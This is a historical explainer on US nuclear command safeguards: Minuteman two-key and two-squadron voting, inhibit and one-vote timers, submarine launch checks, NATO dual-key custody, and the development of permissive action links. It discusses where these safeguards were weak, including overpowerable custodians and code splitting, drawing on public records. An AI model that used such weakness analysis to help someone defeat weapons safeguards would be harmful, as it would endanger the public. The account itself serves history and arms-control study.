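In November 2017 General John Hyten, then the head of Strategic Command, and Robert Kehler, a former head, said publicly that officers would refuse an illegal nuclear order. Blair was not reassured, because the war room normally sends the order to the crews and Strategic Command at the same time, so a general who objected would almost certainly be too late to stop a launch. The generals also had not explained what would make an order illegal. Military lawyers have certified the existing target plans as legal in certain circumstances, but a crew in an underground capsule has no way to find out whether those circumstances exist.

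## Keys and votes: how a missile crew carries out an order

After a Minuteman crew accepts an order as genuine, it must still enable the missiles and then launch them. In *The myth of the big red button*, an article for the Air Force's public affairs service, Wiese quotes an officer who compares enabling a missile to cocking a pistol.

### Two officers, two keys

The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the next steps at Delta One, a launch control center in South Dakota. Each officer took one of the two keys from the red safe, put it into the switch on his own console and strapped himself into his chair. The commander called out a series of letters and numbers, and the deputy repeated each one. At the end of the countdown they turned their keys at the same time. The switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both.

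A launch officer can stop a colleague from launching without orders by not turning his own key, even if he is barely alert. The second of two technicians working on a bomber has a harder task, because he has to notice a wrong act and stop it.

Crews today turn one key and three "cooperative launch switches" at the same moment, according to Wiese. There is apparently one control for each of the crew's four hands.

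In 1961, a year before the first Minuteman missiles were due to go on alert, an Air Force committee under James Fletcher, an aerospace engineer, reviewed their safety. The committee was least sure of the launch officers, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961). These were professional officers who would have to wait underground and turn a switch on command, a post in which, the committee remarked, "the well done job is doing nothing". It called for a study of how long people stay stable in such a place. *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1986) reported that by the 1980s a crew member could spend up to a year of a four-year tour in the underground launch capsules. The committee also wanted a simple barrier to keep the two officers from seeing each other during a launch, presumably so that one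 could not easily threaten the other.

The current rules are in the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023). One officer may sleep on duty, but both must be awake if, for example, the authenticator container is unlocked, the blast door is unsecured or anyone other than certain senior commanders is visiting. Both must authenticate an order before either begins to enable or launch a missile. A commander may deviate from many of the safety rules in an emergency, but nobody may use a weapon without a valid, authenticated order.

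### Votes from two centers

Requiring two keys keeps one officer from launching missiles alone, but two officers who agree can still do it. The Strategic Air Command required two people for almost every nuclear operation, and Fletcher's committee thought this might be enough for aircraft. The committee wanted more than two for Minuteman because 50 missiles could be launched at once.

Those 50 missiles make up a squadron. They stand in unattended silos, linked by buried cables to five launch control centers that each look after ten silos. When a crew turns its keys, it sends a vote. The 20th Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability* explains that a crew can send its vote to any number of missiles in its squadron, and that two different votes enable a launch. At Delta One, the second vote had to come from another center or from an aircraft. At least two crews in different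 places therefore normally have to accept the order and act on it. Once the second vote arrived, gas generators pushed open the 80-ton silo doors and the missiles launched.

The committee also discussed posting one or two officers in a hardened room beside each silo, with a switch that would keep the power off until a launch order came. The Air Force estimated that guarding 600 silos this way around the clock would double each missile's operating cost over five years. It also argued that with a person at every silo, people would relax the other precautions. The committee doubted that argument, since training could address the problem, but it accepted a compromise in which officers in the launch centers would operate an enable system independent of the circuits that carried the launch commands.

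The centers also serve as a check on one another. Under the current rules, at least two centers in a squadron must be able to monitor each missile and send it an inhibit command, which blocks a launch. If a crew sees signs of an unauthorized command to enable or launch, it must immediately begin to inhibit that command.

When a fault leaves a missile exposed, for example because one center could launch it and no other could stop it, personnel must secure it at the silo, usually by locking a safety switch in the "safe" position. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for arms control, this switch isolates the missile from outside launch signals, and maintenance crews already use it when they work underground. The group's *A Simple Method for Taking U.S. Land-Based Nuclear Missiles Off High Alert* (2015) proposes using the switch to take the whole force off alert.

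If one crew's inhibit command could stop any launch for good, a single disloyal or confused crew could keep 50 missiles from launching. The U.S. Air Force committee therefore insisted in 1961 that no launch officer should be able to block a launch permanently. Wiese reports that several launch centers can override one that tries to inhibit an authorized launch. A crew can stop a colleague who acts alone, but it cannot block an authorized launch by the rest of the squadron.

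The committee's engineers pointed out that major accidents had happened most often during tests and exercises, when people had removed one or more safeguards. Today, when the Air Force tests its launch electronics on real silos, technicians first disconnect the cable that would ignite the missile's first stage. A two-person team that did not prepare the silo then checks the work. The test stops unless at least two centers outside it can still monitor and inhibit the squadron's other missiles.

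### When an attack destroys the centers

Under a strict two-vote rule, an enemy that destroyed four of a squadron's five centers could have prevented the launch of 50 missiles that were still intact in their silos.

The committee's engineers judged each proposed design by its safety before a conflict and its effectiveness after an attack. To test effectiveness, they assumed that one center and all 50 missiles had survived. The design that best protected against inadvertent launch was the only one that lost flexibility in this test, because each center's enable switches controlled only its own ten missiles. The committee recommended it anyway and described its purpose as safety first and flexibility second.

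The Air Force also has a way for a single vote to count. A missile that receives only one vote starts a "one-vote timer", which the current rules require to run for at least 30 minutes so that other centers have time to notice the vote and inhibit it. The rules do not specify what happens when the timer runs out, but the delay makes sense only if the lone vote then takes effect. The officer in Wiese's article who says that "one crew can't launch by themselves" is probably describing a squadron whose other crews are alive and watching.

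The length of the delay raises the always/never dilemma again. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) set a minimum of 30 minutes for one version of Minuteman and for the larger Peacekeeper missile, but six hours for the other Minuteman version. Six hours gives the other crews far more time to discover a rogue vote, but a lone surviving crew might have to wait through several more waves of attack.

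Aircraft can also launch the missiles if the launch centers are destroyed. Starting in February 1961, the Strategic Air Command kept an airborne command post, called Looking Glass, aloft around the clock for almost thirty years, with a general aboard. By the mid-1960s more accurate Soviet missiles had put the buried centers in greater danger, according to a *Museum Exhibit* about the program. The command responded by equipping aircraft to launch the missiles by radio. The Navy's E-6 does this job today, under safety rules that the U.S. Air Force writes and the Navy has agreed to follow. In an April 2017 test, pictured in Blair (2018), a control system aboard an E-6 over the Pacific launched an unarmed Minuteman from California.

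An aircraft that could launch the missiles at any time would bypass every ground crew, so the crews normally lock it out and may give it access only after they receive authorization. If no launch control center can keep an unauthorized aircraft out, personnel must make the missile safe at the silo.

If the crews are killed, however, they cannot give anyone else access to the missiles, so the lock has to expire without them. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* discusses a magazine report that crews must send their missiles a kind of stand-down message every six hours, and that the missiles begin to accept commands from an aircraft if no one answers the prompt within ten minutes. Some readers mistook this for an automatic doomsday device, but a missile in this mode still needs a valid launch code from outside. Robert Hopkins, a retired Air Force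 pilot and historian, added that the crew of any other capsule can answer the prompt and that no command aircraft was in the air to receive a request.

In peacetime, however, a squadron with only one working center is far more likely to have a broken cable than to have been hit by a Soviet warhead. The crew must therefore erase its launch codes and keep only the inhibit code, which lets it stop a launch but not start one. In a serious crisis, higher headquarters can send launch panels back to the center, and a second crew must then join the first. All four officers are on duty in the capsule, with at least two awake, and both crews must authenticate the order.

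### What the votes buy

Some invented numbers show why a designer might ask for two votes out of five. Suppose that in a war each center has a probability *a* of surviving, receiving the order and voting, independently of the others. A prompt launch fails if no center votes, which has probability (1 − *a*)^5, or if exactly one does. Any of the five could be that one, so the second probability is 5*a*(1 − *a*)^4. The launch therefore works with probability

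1 − (1 − *a*)^5 − 5*a*(1 − *a*)^4.

If each center has a small probability *r* of sending a vote it should not send in peacetime, the chance that two of the five do so is about 10*r*², because five centers form ten pairs. The table compares the two-vote rule with rules that require one vote or three, taking *r* as one in 1,000.

| Votes required | Launch works if *a* = 0.9 | Launch works if *a* = 0.5 | Chance of enough wrongful votes |
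|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.99999 | 0.97 | about 5*r*, or 1 in 200 |
| Two | 0.9995 | 0.81 | about 10*r*², or 1 in 100,000 |
| Three | 0.991 | 0.50 | about 10*r*³, or 1 in 100 million |

Requiring two votes instead of one makes a wrongful launch 500 times less likely. It barely lowers the chance that a valid order can be carried out if most launch centers survive, but lowers it by about 16 percentage points if each center has an even chance of surviving. In the second case, requiring a third vote would lower that chance by another 31 points to reduce a risk of wrongful launch that is already small.

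The timer restores most of the launch reliability lost by requiring a second vote. If a single vote counts after the delay, the chance of an eventual launch at *a* = 0.5 rises from 0.81 back to 0.97. In peacetime, a wrongful lone vote would succeed only if all four other centers failed to inhibit it. If each failed one time in ten, the chance of a wrongful launch this way would be 5 × 0.001 × 0.1^4, or one in two million, much smaller than the risk from two wrongful votes.

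All these figures depend on *r*, which nobody has measured. They also assume that centers go wrong independently, which the committee doubted was true of people working in similar conditions. The committee was also skeptical of the tiny failure probabilities that engineers quoted for the equipment, because it thought the chance that they had overlooked the worst way to fail was much larger.

### Titan II: one crew, one missile

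The Titan II, a larger missile that served from 1963 to 1987, did not use a voting system. Each of the 54 missiles had its own underground center and a crew of four, including two officers with launch keys. No other crew could confirm or inhibit their decision.

In the same model, a Titan crew launches correctly with probability *a* and wrongly with probability *r*. If *r* is one in 1,000, the chance that at least one of the 54 crews launches wrongly is about 5 percent. The 1,000 Minuteman missiles of the later Cold War were divided among 20 squadrons, and the chance that two crews in the same squadron vote wrongly is about 20 × 10*r*², or 0.02 percent.

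The Titan arrangement had advantages. A Titan crew acting wrongfully could launch only one missile, although a very powerful one, while two wrongful Minuteman votes could launch as many as 50. An attacker also gained less by destroying a Titan center, because only one missile depended on it.

### Submarines: many hands, few judges

A ballistic missile submarine puts far more firepower under one command. It cannot rely on other crews to vote for or inhibit a launch, because it patrols submerged and avoids transmitting. All the checks on its crew therefore had to be aboard or in the launch message.

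Much of a submarine's crew takes part in a launch. Once the captain and the executive officer agree that an order is valid and have announced it on their separate circuits, sailors in the control room bring the boat to launch depth and hold it there while technicians prepare the missiles. The captain uses a key to give permission to fire, and the weapons officer launches the missiles from a separate station. This takes longer than launching from a silo. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* estimates that submarines can launch within 15 minutes of a president's decision, compared with a couple of minutes for land-based missiles.

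A captain who wanted to start a war would therefore need a lot of help. In *Deliberate Nuclear War*, Williscroft (1993) considered whether a submarine commander or a few conspirators could launch without the president. He thought the safeguards nearly ruled this out, including the sealed authenticators, the vetting of the crew and two-man control over everything connected with launch authorization. He wrote that people who shared this control could not be close friends, and that if they became close, they had to report it and accept reassignment.

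The large number of sailors who take part in a submarine launch is weaker protection than it seems, because most of them never see the message. They know only what they hear over the loudspeakers, and the man holding the boat at launch depth cannot judge whether the order is real. Only the few people who decode and authenticate the message can catch a false order. In a Minuteman squadron, by contrast, every crew that votes has first checked the message for itself.

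Until the 1990s, a submarine's crew could operate its launch system without anything from outside the submarine. According to Lyman, the Navy began locking the captain's key in a safe in October 1997. Williscroft's account of 1993 fits that date, since it mentions no outside code for the keys. The change reduced readiness only slightly, because the message that carries the launch order also carries what the crew needs to open the safe.

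## Dual-key control of United States weapons in NATO countries

In the late 1950s the United States began to arm its NATO allies under arrangements meant to require two governments to act before a nuclear weapon could be used, whereas both officers in a Minuteman capsule serve the same government. Allied forces operated the missiles and aircraft. Americans kept custody of the warheads and, depending on the weapon, held a launch key, withheld a removable part or posted a guard beside the bomb.

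### The legal problem

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbade anyone, including a foreign government, to possess an American atomic weapon. But NATO's strategy required allied forces to be able to use such weapons almost at once. According to the Department of Defense's history of nuclear weapons custody, the United States had decided in 1954 to make nuclear weapons available to NATO forces because the allies had missed their targets for conventional troops. By 1956 the alliance had told its supreme commander to count on using tactical nuclear weapons from the start of a war.

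In November 1957 the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed that Americans hold and maintain the weapons, while the ally would build the storage sites, defend them against outside attack and house the American unit. That December, NATO's heads of government agreed in Paris to set up stocks of warheads in Europe. One American general served both as NATO's supreme commander and as commander of United States forces in Europe. If he received authority to use the weapons as NATO commander, he would order American units, as their United States commander, to hand them to allied crews, so the release ran through American channels.

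Officials at the State Department, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission agreed that, for the United States to keep custody, Americans had to control the weapons so closely that it would take "an act of force" to get one, or information about one, without permission. This standard did not specify how much force, or how long an American guard should be able to hold out.

The United States then negotiated a stockpile agreement with each ally. According to *State Department Role in Atomic Weapon Stockpile Custodial Arrangements*, these agreements did not define or even imply how Americans would keep control. A typical clause, from the agreement with West Germany, made custody "the responsibility of the United States" and provided for American personnel. The armed services settled the practical details among themselves.

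Most host governments asked for little. According to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*, the West German and Italian governments did not object to the weapons or ask when or how the United States might use them. In 1959, however, France demanded that the United States remove its nuclear weapons and the aircraft that carried them from French soil. One fighter wing moved its alert aircraft to Spangdahlem in West Germany, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Victor Alert*.

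Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, oversaw the government's nuclear weapons activities. In 1958 the committee backed amendments that let the United States give allies non-nuclear parts of weapons and more information about their design. In return it won a 60-day waiting period for each new military cooperation agreement, during which the two houses could veto the agreement.

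While the Pentagon was seeking those amendments, General Herbert Loper assured the committee in January 1958 that allies would have everything loaded and ready except the nuclear component, which Americans would keep until the President released it. He was speaking of older weapons, but the sealed weapons about to replace them had no separate core that Americans could keep.

The Pentagon found other ways to control some of these weapons. American custodians normally kept the warheads for short-range rockets and heavy artillery in storage. If a commander ordered crews to fit them during an alert, the custodians would still hold the arming plug, without which the warhead could not detonate. Nike Hercules, an antiaircraft missile, had to stand ready on its launcher, so Americans kept its arming plug and motor igniters and controlled the firing console. The Pentagon thought that removing a vital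 part would cause too much delay for longer-range missiles and alert aircraft.

### Thor in Britain

In February 1958 Britain agreed to take 60 Thor missiles, which could reach the western Soviet Union from England. The Royal Air Force owned and operated them, and the United States kept custody of the warheads. The two governments agreed to decide jointly on any launch. A British officer held one key and an American officer held the other, and an armed launch required both keys.

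The two keys gave each government a veto. A false or reckless order from one capital would reach only one of the key holders, so the arrangement protected against a kind of error that the two keys in a Minuteman capsule cannot prevent. It also meant that Britain could not fire if the American officer had lost contact with his superiors, even if British cities were already under attack.

The arrangement left the legal question open because an American warhead sat on a British-owned missile in peacetime. The Pentagon relied on the agreement between the governments and the American officer's power to stop a launch, and argued that this power amounted to full possession of the warhead. James Ramey, the committee's staff director, replied in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that the United States had joint custody at most. He accepted that there might be good military reasons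 for the system but thought Congress should have heard about it before it began.

Ramey had the stronger argument about possession. A key lets its holder prevent a launch, but it does not give him possession of a warhead on another country's missile at that country's base. The Pentagon's reading makes sense only if Congress cared who could use the weapons but not who held them, and officials had told Congress the opposite in 1958.

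The committee also had to ask for official information about the two-key system. Ramey noted that reporters had meanwhile toured a Thor base in England and published photographs of the keys, and that later pictures showed an American major holding his key beside the launch panel. The Pentagon kept the arrangement secret until the committee inquired.

### Jupiter in Italy and Turkey

Jupiter was a similar missile, and the United States placed 30 in Italy and 15 in Turkey. The best account of how the keys worked there is *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962), by a State Department observer who toured ten NATO installations with defense and atomic energy officials in April 1962.

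Most launch positions held three missiles, standing upright with their warheads attached and ready to fire within 15 minutes. Two fences, 20 feet apart and topped with barbed wire, enclosed each position. Host-country soldiers checked credentials at the gate, and others patrolled inside and out. The American team had six air policemen and three officers. Usually one policeman at a time walked among the missiles to keep the warheads under "surveillance". He carried a pistol to protect himself, and his superiors told the visitors several times that he was not a guard.

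One of the three officers was always on duty in a van as the American check on a launch, wearing three keys, one for each missile. Each key opened a lock that allowed the crew to fuel the missile and make its final preparations. A separate firing key stayed in a safe until an authenticated order arrived from NATO's military headquarters.

Americans could stop a launch this way, but they could not remove their own warheads, or destroy them by the planned method, without the host's help. Only the host's crew could operate the equipment that lowered a missile to the ground. Even with that help, flying all the warheads out of one of the two countries would have taken 45 hours. The observer concluded that American custody of the Jupiter warheads was "essentially symbolic". He thought the Justice Department had been right when it first called the arrangement "joint custody", and he found it hard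 to defend the word "exclusive", which American diplomats had used to the Soviet government two years earlier.

He still judged the system well designed against every unauthorized use except a deliberate decision by the host country's forces or a revolt by local troops. Targeting offered some protection even in those cases. A special staff of American officers at NATO headquarters calculated the targets, and nobody at the launch positions was thought to know how to enter new ones. Rebels who captured a Jupiter would therefore have had a missile aimed at the Soviet bloc, which would have been of little use in a civil war.

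The keys did not protect against accidents. At one position, an explosive cord designed to separate the parts of the missile in flight went off during an inspection and shifted the top section, which held the warhead, slightly out of place. People at the time blamed a short circuit caused by moisture. If the section had fallen, the warhead's high explosive might have gone off.

### American bombs on allied aircraft

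Allied fighter-bombers on alert had no second key. The check on an unauthorized flight was an American standing next to the aircraft. The planes had American bombs already attached and could take off within 15 minutes. At the West German base that the observer described in most detail, the bomb needed no further preparation before takeoff, and the pilot finished arming it in the air.

German troops controlled the fenced area where the aircraft stood, and the American party could not enter until the base commander had received permission from his superiors. Inside, one American officer manned the communications, and one American custodian stood by each aircraft with a pistol. He could use it only to defend his life or at the request of the Germans. A German guard with a machine pistol stood almost alongside him.

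A circle on the pavement around each aircraft marked a no-lone zone. The Air Force had intended two Americans to watch each other there, but by 1962 a German guard and an American custodian were doing so instead. An observer took this as a sign of how closely allied personnel had become involved with the weapons.

This was a weak form of the two-person rule. The base's written rule required a companion with comparable nuclear knowledge, but about nine in ten of the German guards were draftees. When crews swapped alert aircraft, a German team surrounded the site but had to look away while Americans performed a secret operation on the bomb behind a screen, so the guards could not tell whether it was done correctly. The German could stop a lone American from approaching the bomb, and the American could raise the alarm about the German, but neither was well placed to catch the other's technical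 errors.

The same base stored its other bombs in bunkers under tighter American control. A custodian controlled the gate, and each bunker had two locks, with a different American holding each key. But the custodian's partner at the gate was a German translator, and apparently nobody had told him that he was supposed to stop an American from entering a bunker alone.

Army units handled their weapons more strictly. They kept the warheads apart from the rockets and guns, and their American guards had orders to use their weapons against anyone who tried to reach a warhead without authority. At one Jupiter base, American officers acknowledged that the United States handled security in the main base's storage area but left security at the launch positions to the host country. The storage area seldom held warheads and contained nothing that could launch them. The observer concluded that American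 safeguards were weakest where the danger was greatest.

Lawyers and politicians held three views on whether the alert aircraft were legal. At a hearing in February 1960 Representative Chet Holifield, then the Joint Committee's acting chairman, accepted that an American beside a parked aircraft was almost the same as a soldier guarding a bunker. But he said that possession passed to the ally once "the wheels are up", and that the President had no constitutional power to allow that before an attack. Senator Clinton Anderson thought that a bomb attached to an allied aircraft was in joint custody even on the ground, and that Congress had to change the law to permit it. The Pentagon and the State Department held that the aircraft were legal on the ground and that the President could let them take off when an attack was imminent.

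The quarrel also affected a Pentagon plan to supply British interceptors with Genie, an air-to-air rocket with a nuclear warhead. The interceptors would have flown armed during an alert, before any enemy had fired. The committee held up the plan in late 1959, and it lapsed the next summer for lack of money. The Eisenhower administration declined to propose a law on joint possession because it feared that one would limit its freedom of action.

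### The Joint Committee's tour

In November and December 1960, Holifield and four other members of the committee visited more than 15 nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. John Graham of the Atomic Energy Commission and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos laboratory, went with them.

Agnew recalled stopping at a base where American bombs hung on German aircraft. According to Gizmodo, which relays the National Security Archive's account, he advised the American guard to shoot at the bombs if the guard ever feared that someone would misuse them. A lone guard with a pistol had no good way to stop a pilot who had decided to take off. Agnew told this story from memory many years afterward, but it fits what the State Department observer found in 1962.

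The members also worried about communications. At one base the Americans depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the supreme commander in Paris. Any order to release weapons or hold them back would have to come through such lines.

Holifield sent the group's report to President Kennedy on February 15, 1961. In the covering letter, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) warned him about the risk of accidents and unauthorized use under the "fictional" custody system. The report accused the State and Defense Departments of failing to comply with the intent of the Atomic Energy Act. It said there were serious doubts whether the alert procedures were legal, and that the government should ask Congress to change the law if it wanted to share possession of its weapons with allies.

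The members also complained about how the arrangements had been made. NATO's supreme commander had decided in January 1960 to put complete weapons on allied aircraft and missiles on alert, and the practice had started in July, but the committee learned of it only afterward. The government had also concluded stockpile agreements with some allies without the cooperation agreement that Congress had the right to review. The members asked that future agreements between governments include the custody rules, so that Congress could examine them, instead of leaving those rules to the armed services.

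The members' recommendations included permissive action links on every American nuclear weapon in NATO Europe, at least two American custodians with each weapon in transit, independent American transport to remove warheads in an emergency, and training manuals in the languages of the allied crews. They opposed the five Jupiter sites planned for Turkey and suggested assigning Polaris submarine missiles to NATO instead. They feared espionage and sabotage in countries with unstable governments, and Holifield later spoke of guarding against a "Colonel's Revolt".

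At a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) the following year, he said the group had seen "just a token custody" on the American side, and that friendly nations had custody of the weapons for all practical purposes.

### The military's answer

The Pentagon first argued that, under its definition, the United States had custody as long as an American could block the launch and nobody could take the weapon without force. This did not address the committee's fear that somebody might use force.

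In August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Kennedy asked a task force under General Earle Partridge to urgently review control of nuclear weapons in NATO Europe. According to *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, an OpEdNews reprint of a National Security Archive posting, the task force judged the safeguards adequate for weapons under American control, the ones that had worried the committee's members least. It also recommended steps to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to allied forces, so the military reviewers accepted part of the committee's case.

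American officers told the 1962 survey group that technicians had fitted the recommended safety devices to the weapon the committee had called hazardous. Custodial units had to study their hosts' languages, and engineers were building a new radio system that would let the American commander reach his custodians directly. Kennedy decided in the spring of 1962 to resume sending weapons to allied forces, as officials explained to the committee in *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962). That June he ordered locks for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO.

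### What two governments could stop

A physical dual key protected well against one government acting alone through its normal chain of command. If the British or Italian government had ordered a launch against American wishes, the American officer could have refused to turn his key, and the ally's crew could have refused if only Washington had wanted to launch. Neither officer needed to judge whether the other's order was wise, since he could wait for an order from his own government.

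The arrangement gave much less protection against an ally prepared to use force. The host country supplied the gate guards, the patrols, the reinforcements and often the transport, so the force meant to defend the weapons was also the one most able to take them. The observer thought that allied units could have taken the weapons on alert whenever they felt it necessary, and that the United States had no effective plan to prevent it. He did not expect treachery. He thought the main danger was a serious crisis with the Soviet Union in which the allies disagreed and a local commander under threat used everything he had.

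That possibility also undermined American plans for a "pause", when leaders could hold back nuclear weapons and decide whether to go further. A pause would have meant little if allied units could launch without consent. The observer wanted the custodians to become real guards with exclusive control of the alert areas, and the aircraft to carry a device that let Americans prevent takeoff. He also suggested mixing nationalities, so that a country's troops would not be the only ones guarding the weapons on its soil. He proposed, with some irony, showing NATO's foreign and defense ministers around the bases to reassure them that their forces could act if ordered.

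General Lyman Lemnitzer, who was about to become NATO's supreme commander, told the committee in September 1962 that communications would be "tenuous" in a nuclear war and that poorly planned controls could, in effect, disarm his own forces. Holifield largely agreed about American units. He wanted stronger control where allies had access to the weapons, but thought it unnecessary on American ships.

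### American bombs in Europe today

The Thor and Jupiter missiles left Europe in 1963. Nuclear-capable aircraft remain, though none now stand on 15-minute alert with bombs aboard. By outside estimates, the United States keeps about 100 B61 bombs at bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. Allied pilots in several of these countries train to drop them, and Russia has cited the practice to justify stationing its own weapons in Belarus.

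The bombs are stored in vaults in the floors of aircraft shelters. An aircraft and its bomb may therefore be in the same building, but the bomb stays locked below ground in American custody until somebody orders its release. This restores much of the separation that Loper promised Congress in 1958. It also avoids the weekly convoys on public roads that the German base needed in 1962 to move bombs between the bunkers and the alert aircraft. The Americans still depend on the host country, however. After the failed coup in Turkey in July 2016, the Turkish authorities arrested the Turkish commander of Incirlik, the air base widely believed to hold American bombs, and cut off its outside power for several days.

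In June 2025 the British government announced that it would buy 12 F-35A fighters and join NATO's nuclear mission with them. The aircraft would carry American bombs. A prime minister can order Britain's missile submarines to fire without American approval, but could not order a nuclear strike with these aircraft unless Americans released the bombs first.

Allies and critics disagree about how much of a veto the host countries have. NATO says a nuclear mission needs explicit approval from its Nuclear Planning Group, which includes every ally except France, and authorization from the American president and the British prime minister. Because the alliance decides by consensus, this seems to give every member a veto. Critics reply that the United States has never accepted a legal duty to wait for agreement, and that NATO's 1962 guidelines provided for consultation only if time and circumstances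 permitted.

The skeptics are right that a host has no veto over American weapons on American aircraft, which the president can order into action without allied participation. The host does have a veto over weapons on allied aircraft, because its own pilot has to fly the mission and its government can tell him not to. A host can also ask the United States to remove its bombs, as France did, but it cannot make the United States release one for use.

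## Permissive action links: code locks on the weapons

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that blocks the arming or launch of a weapon until someone enters the right code. In 1960, an American custodian beside an allied aircraft could object if the pilot prepared to take off without permission, but his objection would not stop the bomb from working. If the bomb had a PAL, troops who overpowered the custodian could not readily use it.

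### How the locks work

The early PAL for missile warheads and many bombs was an electromechanical switch inside the weapon that blocked arming until it received a preset number. Missile crews sent the number from a portable device plugged into the weapon, and a later model let an aircrew send it from the cockpit. Other weapons had a mechanical combination lock, like the one on a safe, which covered a part the crew needed for arming. Some of these combinations were long enough to split in half between two people, so that neither could open the lock alone.

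In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, computer security researcher Bellovin (2004) pieced together the locks' later history from published and declassified records and found that newer codes have six or twelve digits. Some locks accept separate codes for arming different groups of weapons, for testing, and for changing the code. After too many wrong entries, the newer weapons disable themselves, and only the weapons plant can restore them.

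Without a limit on tries, even a stranger would eventually find the code. The longer code protects against someone who already holds half of it. Suppose a lock allows ten tries (an invented figure). A stranger guessing at a six-digit code has a one-in-100,000 chance of getting it right. But if two people hold three digits each, either of them has only 1,000 possibilities left and a one-in-100 chance. With twelve digits, each person would still be missing six, and the chance would fall back to one in 100,000.

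### From safety switch to lock

The coded switch began as a safety device. Sandia's environmental sensing devices responded to the conditions of flight, so they didn't suit nuclear demolition charges, which soldiers would have placed by hand. According to Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, the Sandia engineer Donald Wilkes invented a switch that closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon, which took the place of flight conditions. Stevens calls the pulses a code, though not in the cryptographic sense.

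In 1960 his colleagues Leon Smith and Don Cotter described this work to Harold Agnew, who led the weapons division at Los Alamos. After returning from the Joint Committee's tour of NATO bases, Agnew realized that a switch requiring a particular signal could also prevent anyone who did not know the signal from using a weapon. In January 1961, Los Alamos and Sandia sent the Atomic Energy Commission a memorandum on the need for such locks, with a description of a prototype. John Foster, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, also advised the committee and worked with Agnew and Cotter on the options.

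Accounts differ on who had the idea first. Citizendium's *Permissive Action Link* notes that the Joint Committee claimed credit, but that there is evidence the idea came from Iklé at RAND, who did not press his claim. Agnew deserves credit for connecting an existing device with the problem of custody in Europe, and the committee for making the government listen.

The armed services resisted the locks. According to Bellovin, they resented the suggestion that American troops could not be trusted, and they feared that a lock would make weapons less reliable. Three high-level groups studied the question between the spring of 1961 and the following winter, and some of them thought that better security would be enough without new hardware. During these studies, the services also insisted on changing the device's name from "prescribed action link", Sandia's term, to "permissive action link".

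General Lemnitzer raised the more serious objection, that a broken link to headquarters could leave American troops with weapons that did not work. A lock that depends on a distant code does add a new way for a weapon to fail. The committee shared part of his concern. Its 1961 report had recommended electronic devices to improve custody and command, but at the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) hearing in September 1962, Holifield said that putting them on all weapons, even those wholly in American hands, went further than the members had anticipated. They had written to Kennedy to warn against fitting the locks everywhere before anyone had experience with them.

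Bellovin thinks the generals eventually accepted the locks because they gave them more freedom in where they put weapons. The generals wanted nuclear weapons close to the West German border, where a Soviet advance might overrun them in the first days of a war. With locks, they could put weapons there without the Soviet army gaining a usable bomb if it captured one.

### Memorandum 160

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, set out the choices in a memorandum of May 29, 1962, attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He listed four possible aims for a lock, each technically harder than the one before:

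1. to stop a single mentally ill person;
2. to meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. to prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in battle;
4. to make a weapon useless to an organized group or a foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought that existing measures already met the first aim at least in part. Fully meeting the fourth required more work on weapons that would destroy themselves if someone tampered with the lock. He wrote that the available equipment would give "probably decisive" protection against a disturbed individual and would deter unauthorized use by the troops who held the weapons, but he did not claim that it would stop a determined government with plenty of time.

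Wiesner proposed to start at once with equipment still in development. Bombs and longer-range missiles would get the electromechanical switch. Some bombs that could not easily take the switch would get combination locks for the time being. The arming plugs for these bombs, for short-range missiles and for eight-inch artillery shells would go into safes that could destroy their contents. He had no lock for the Davy Crockett, a very small weapon that troops might carry well forward.

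The cheapest of his five options covered only the Jupiter missiles and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. It would cost $2.9 million and take until June 1963. The broadest covered every American nuclear weapon sent to NATO commands, including those for American units, for bases in Britain and for carrier aircraft in European waters. It would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. On June 6, 1962, Kennedy chose the broadest option in National Security Action Memorandum 160 and ordered urgent research on better locks.

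Although the custody dispute had been about allies, Kennedy included American units for two reasons. One was diplomatic. Holifield complained at the September hearing that White House, State and Defense officials wanted the United States to follow a uniform policy across NATO, a principle he thought mistaken. The other reason was that American troops could also misuse a weapon. According to the National Security Archive text that OpEdNews reprints, officials wanted to prevent front-line commanders from deciding on their own to fire if a stronger conventional force overran them.

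### A slow rollout

Air Force units guarding missiles had the first conversion kits only about seven months after the money became available, according to Stevens. Smith and Cotter flew to Europe to help the military work out how to store codes and release them on the president's order. Their successors there dealt with unreliable batteries and chargers, and with soldiers who, Stevens recalls, deeply resented the new equipment.

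The project did not keep to its original schedule. President and the Bomb's *Document Library* shows that it received the highest national priority in March 1963, and that in July 1964 the deputy defense secretary wrote to the White House about a "modified installation" on various weapons. Some weapons had their locks by the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but the Jupiter missiles in Turkey did not. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's permission.

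In July 1974, twelve years after Kennedy's order, Turkey invaded Cyprus following a coup there backed by the Greek military government, and Greece and Turkey came close to war. Both had American nuclear weapons on their soil. Defense Secretary Schlesinger learned that many of the tactical weapons still had no PALs, and that some commanders in the two countries wanted to get hold of the weapons. Bellovin adds that the army and air force of one country apparently confronted each other over the American weapons, though he does not say which country.

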